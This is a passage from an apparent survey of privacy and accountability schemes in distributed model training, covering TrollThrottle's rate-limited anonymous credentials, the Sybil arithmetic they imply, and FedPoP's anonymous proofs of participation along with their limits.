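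The scheme also can't catch a participant that trains on swapped labels and keeps its updates below the size limit, because this never counts as a fault. A participant can commit $q-1$ faults without losing its anonymity. A higher $q$ makes it less likely that honest participants are exposed by accident, but it gives an attacker more attempts.

### Allowing several updates per person

Some systems let each person contribute more than once, up to a limit. *TrollThrottle* (Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this for comments on news websites. Each person can post at most $\tau$ comments per day, and nobody can tell which comments come from the same person.

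A commenter signs each comment with a label $(t,i)$, where $t$ is the day and $i$ is a number from 1 to $\tau$. The signature contains a pseudonym computed from the person's secret and the label. Different labels give unrelated pseudonyms, but using a label twice gives the same pseudonym twice, and the websites discard the repeat. Someone who wants to post $n$ comments in a day therefore needs

$$\left\lceil\frac{n}{\tau}\right\rceil$$

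identities, where the brackets mean rounding up. Esiyok and colleagues estimated that the extra computing for a day's 4.9 million comments on Reddit would cost \$3.60.

In distributed training, this could let volunteers run up to three machines each without revealing which machines belong to the same volunteer. If $t$ is the round and $\tau=3$, an attacker who wanted 100 places would need 34 identities. But attackers would use all their places, while many honest volunteers have only one machine. If 90 honest volunteers use one place each and ten attackers use three each, the attackers hold 25% of the places, up from 10% if everyone had one.

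If the system limits each phone to 20 updates per month, an attacker could still use all 20 labels in a single round, so the system would also need a serial number for each round.

Esiyok and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also affects honest heavy users. It does not block anyone for bad behaviour. The issuer can exclude a person by not renewing their credential, but only if it knows whom to exclude.

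### Proving participation afterwards

FedPoP lets people prove that they helped train a model without revealing their names to the company that uses the model. They could use the proof to claim a share of the profits, for instance.

After a round of training, the participants sign the new model together. The signature is valid only if a minimum number of them contribute, and it doesn't show which ones did. The server also gives each of them the same secret key. Later, a participant shows the company the signature and answers a challenge that requires the key. The company learns that someone who took part is making the claim, but not who, and it can't connect two claims by the same person.

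With 100 participants, of whom at least 90 had to stay online, this added 0.97 seconds to a round. A later proof took 0.06 seconds. Setting up the signing keys took 49 seconds.

FedPoP doesn't control who can join. Participants are anonymous to the company but not to the training server. İşler and colleagues leave poisoning outside the scope of their work. The company can't count participants from the proofs, since ten proofs could come from one person. Because all participants have the same signature and key, one could pass them to an outsider, who could then claim to have taken part.

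This makes the proof less useful for a deletion request. It can show the company that the request comes from someone with a participant's key, but not whose contribution to remove.
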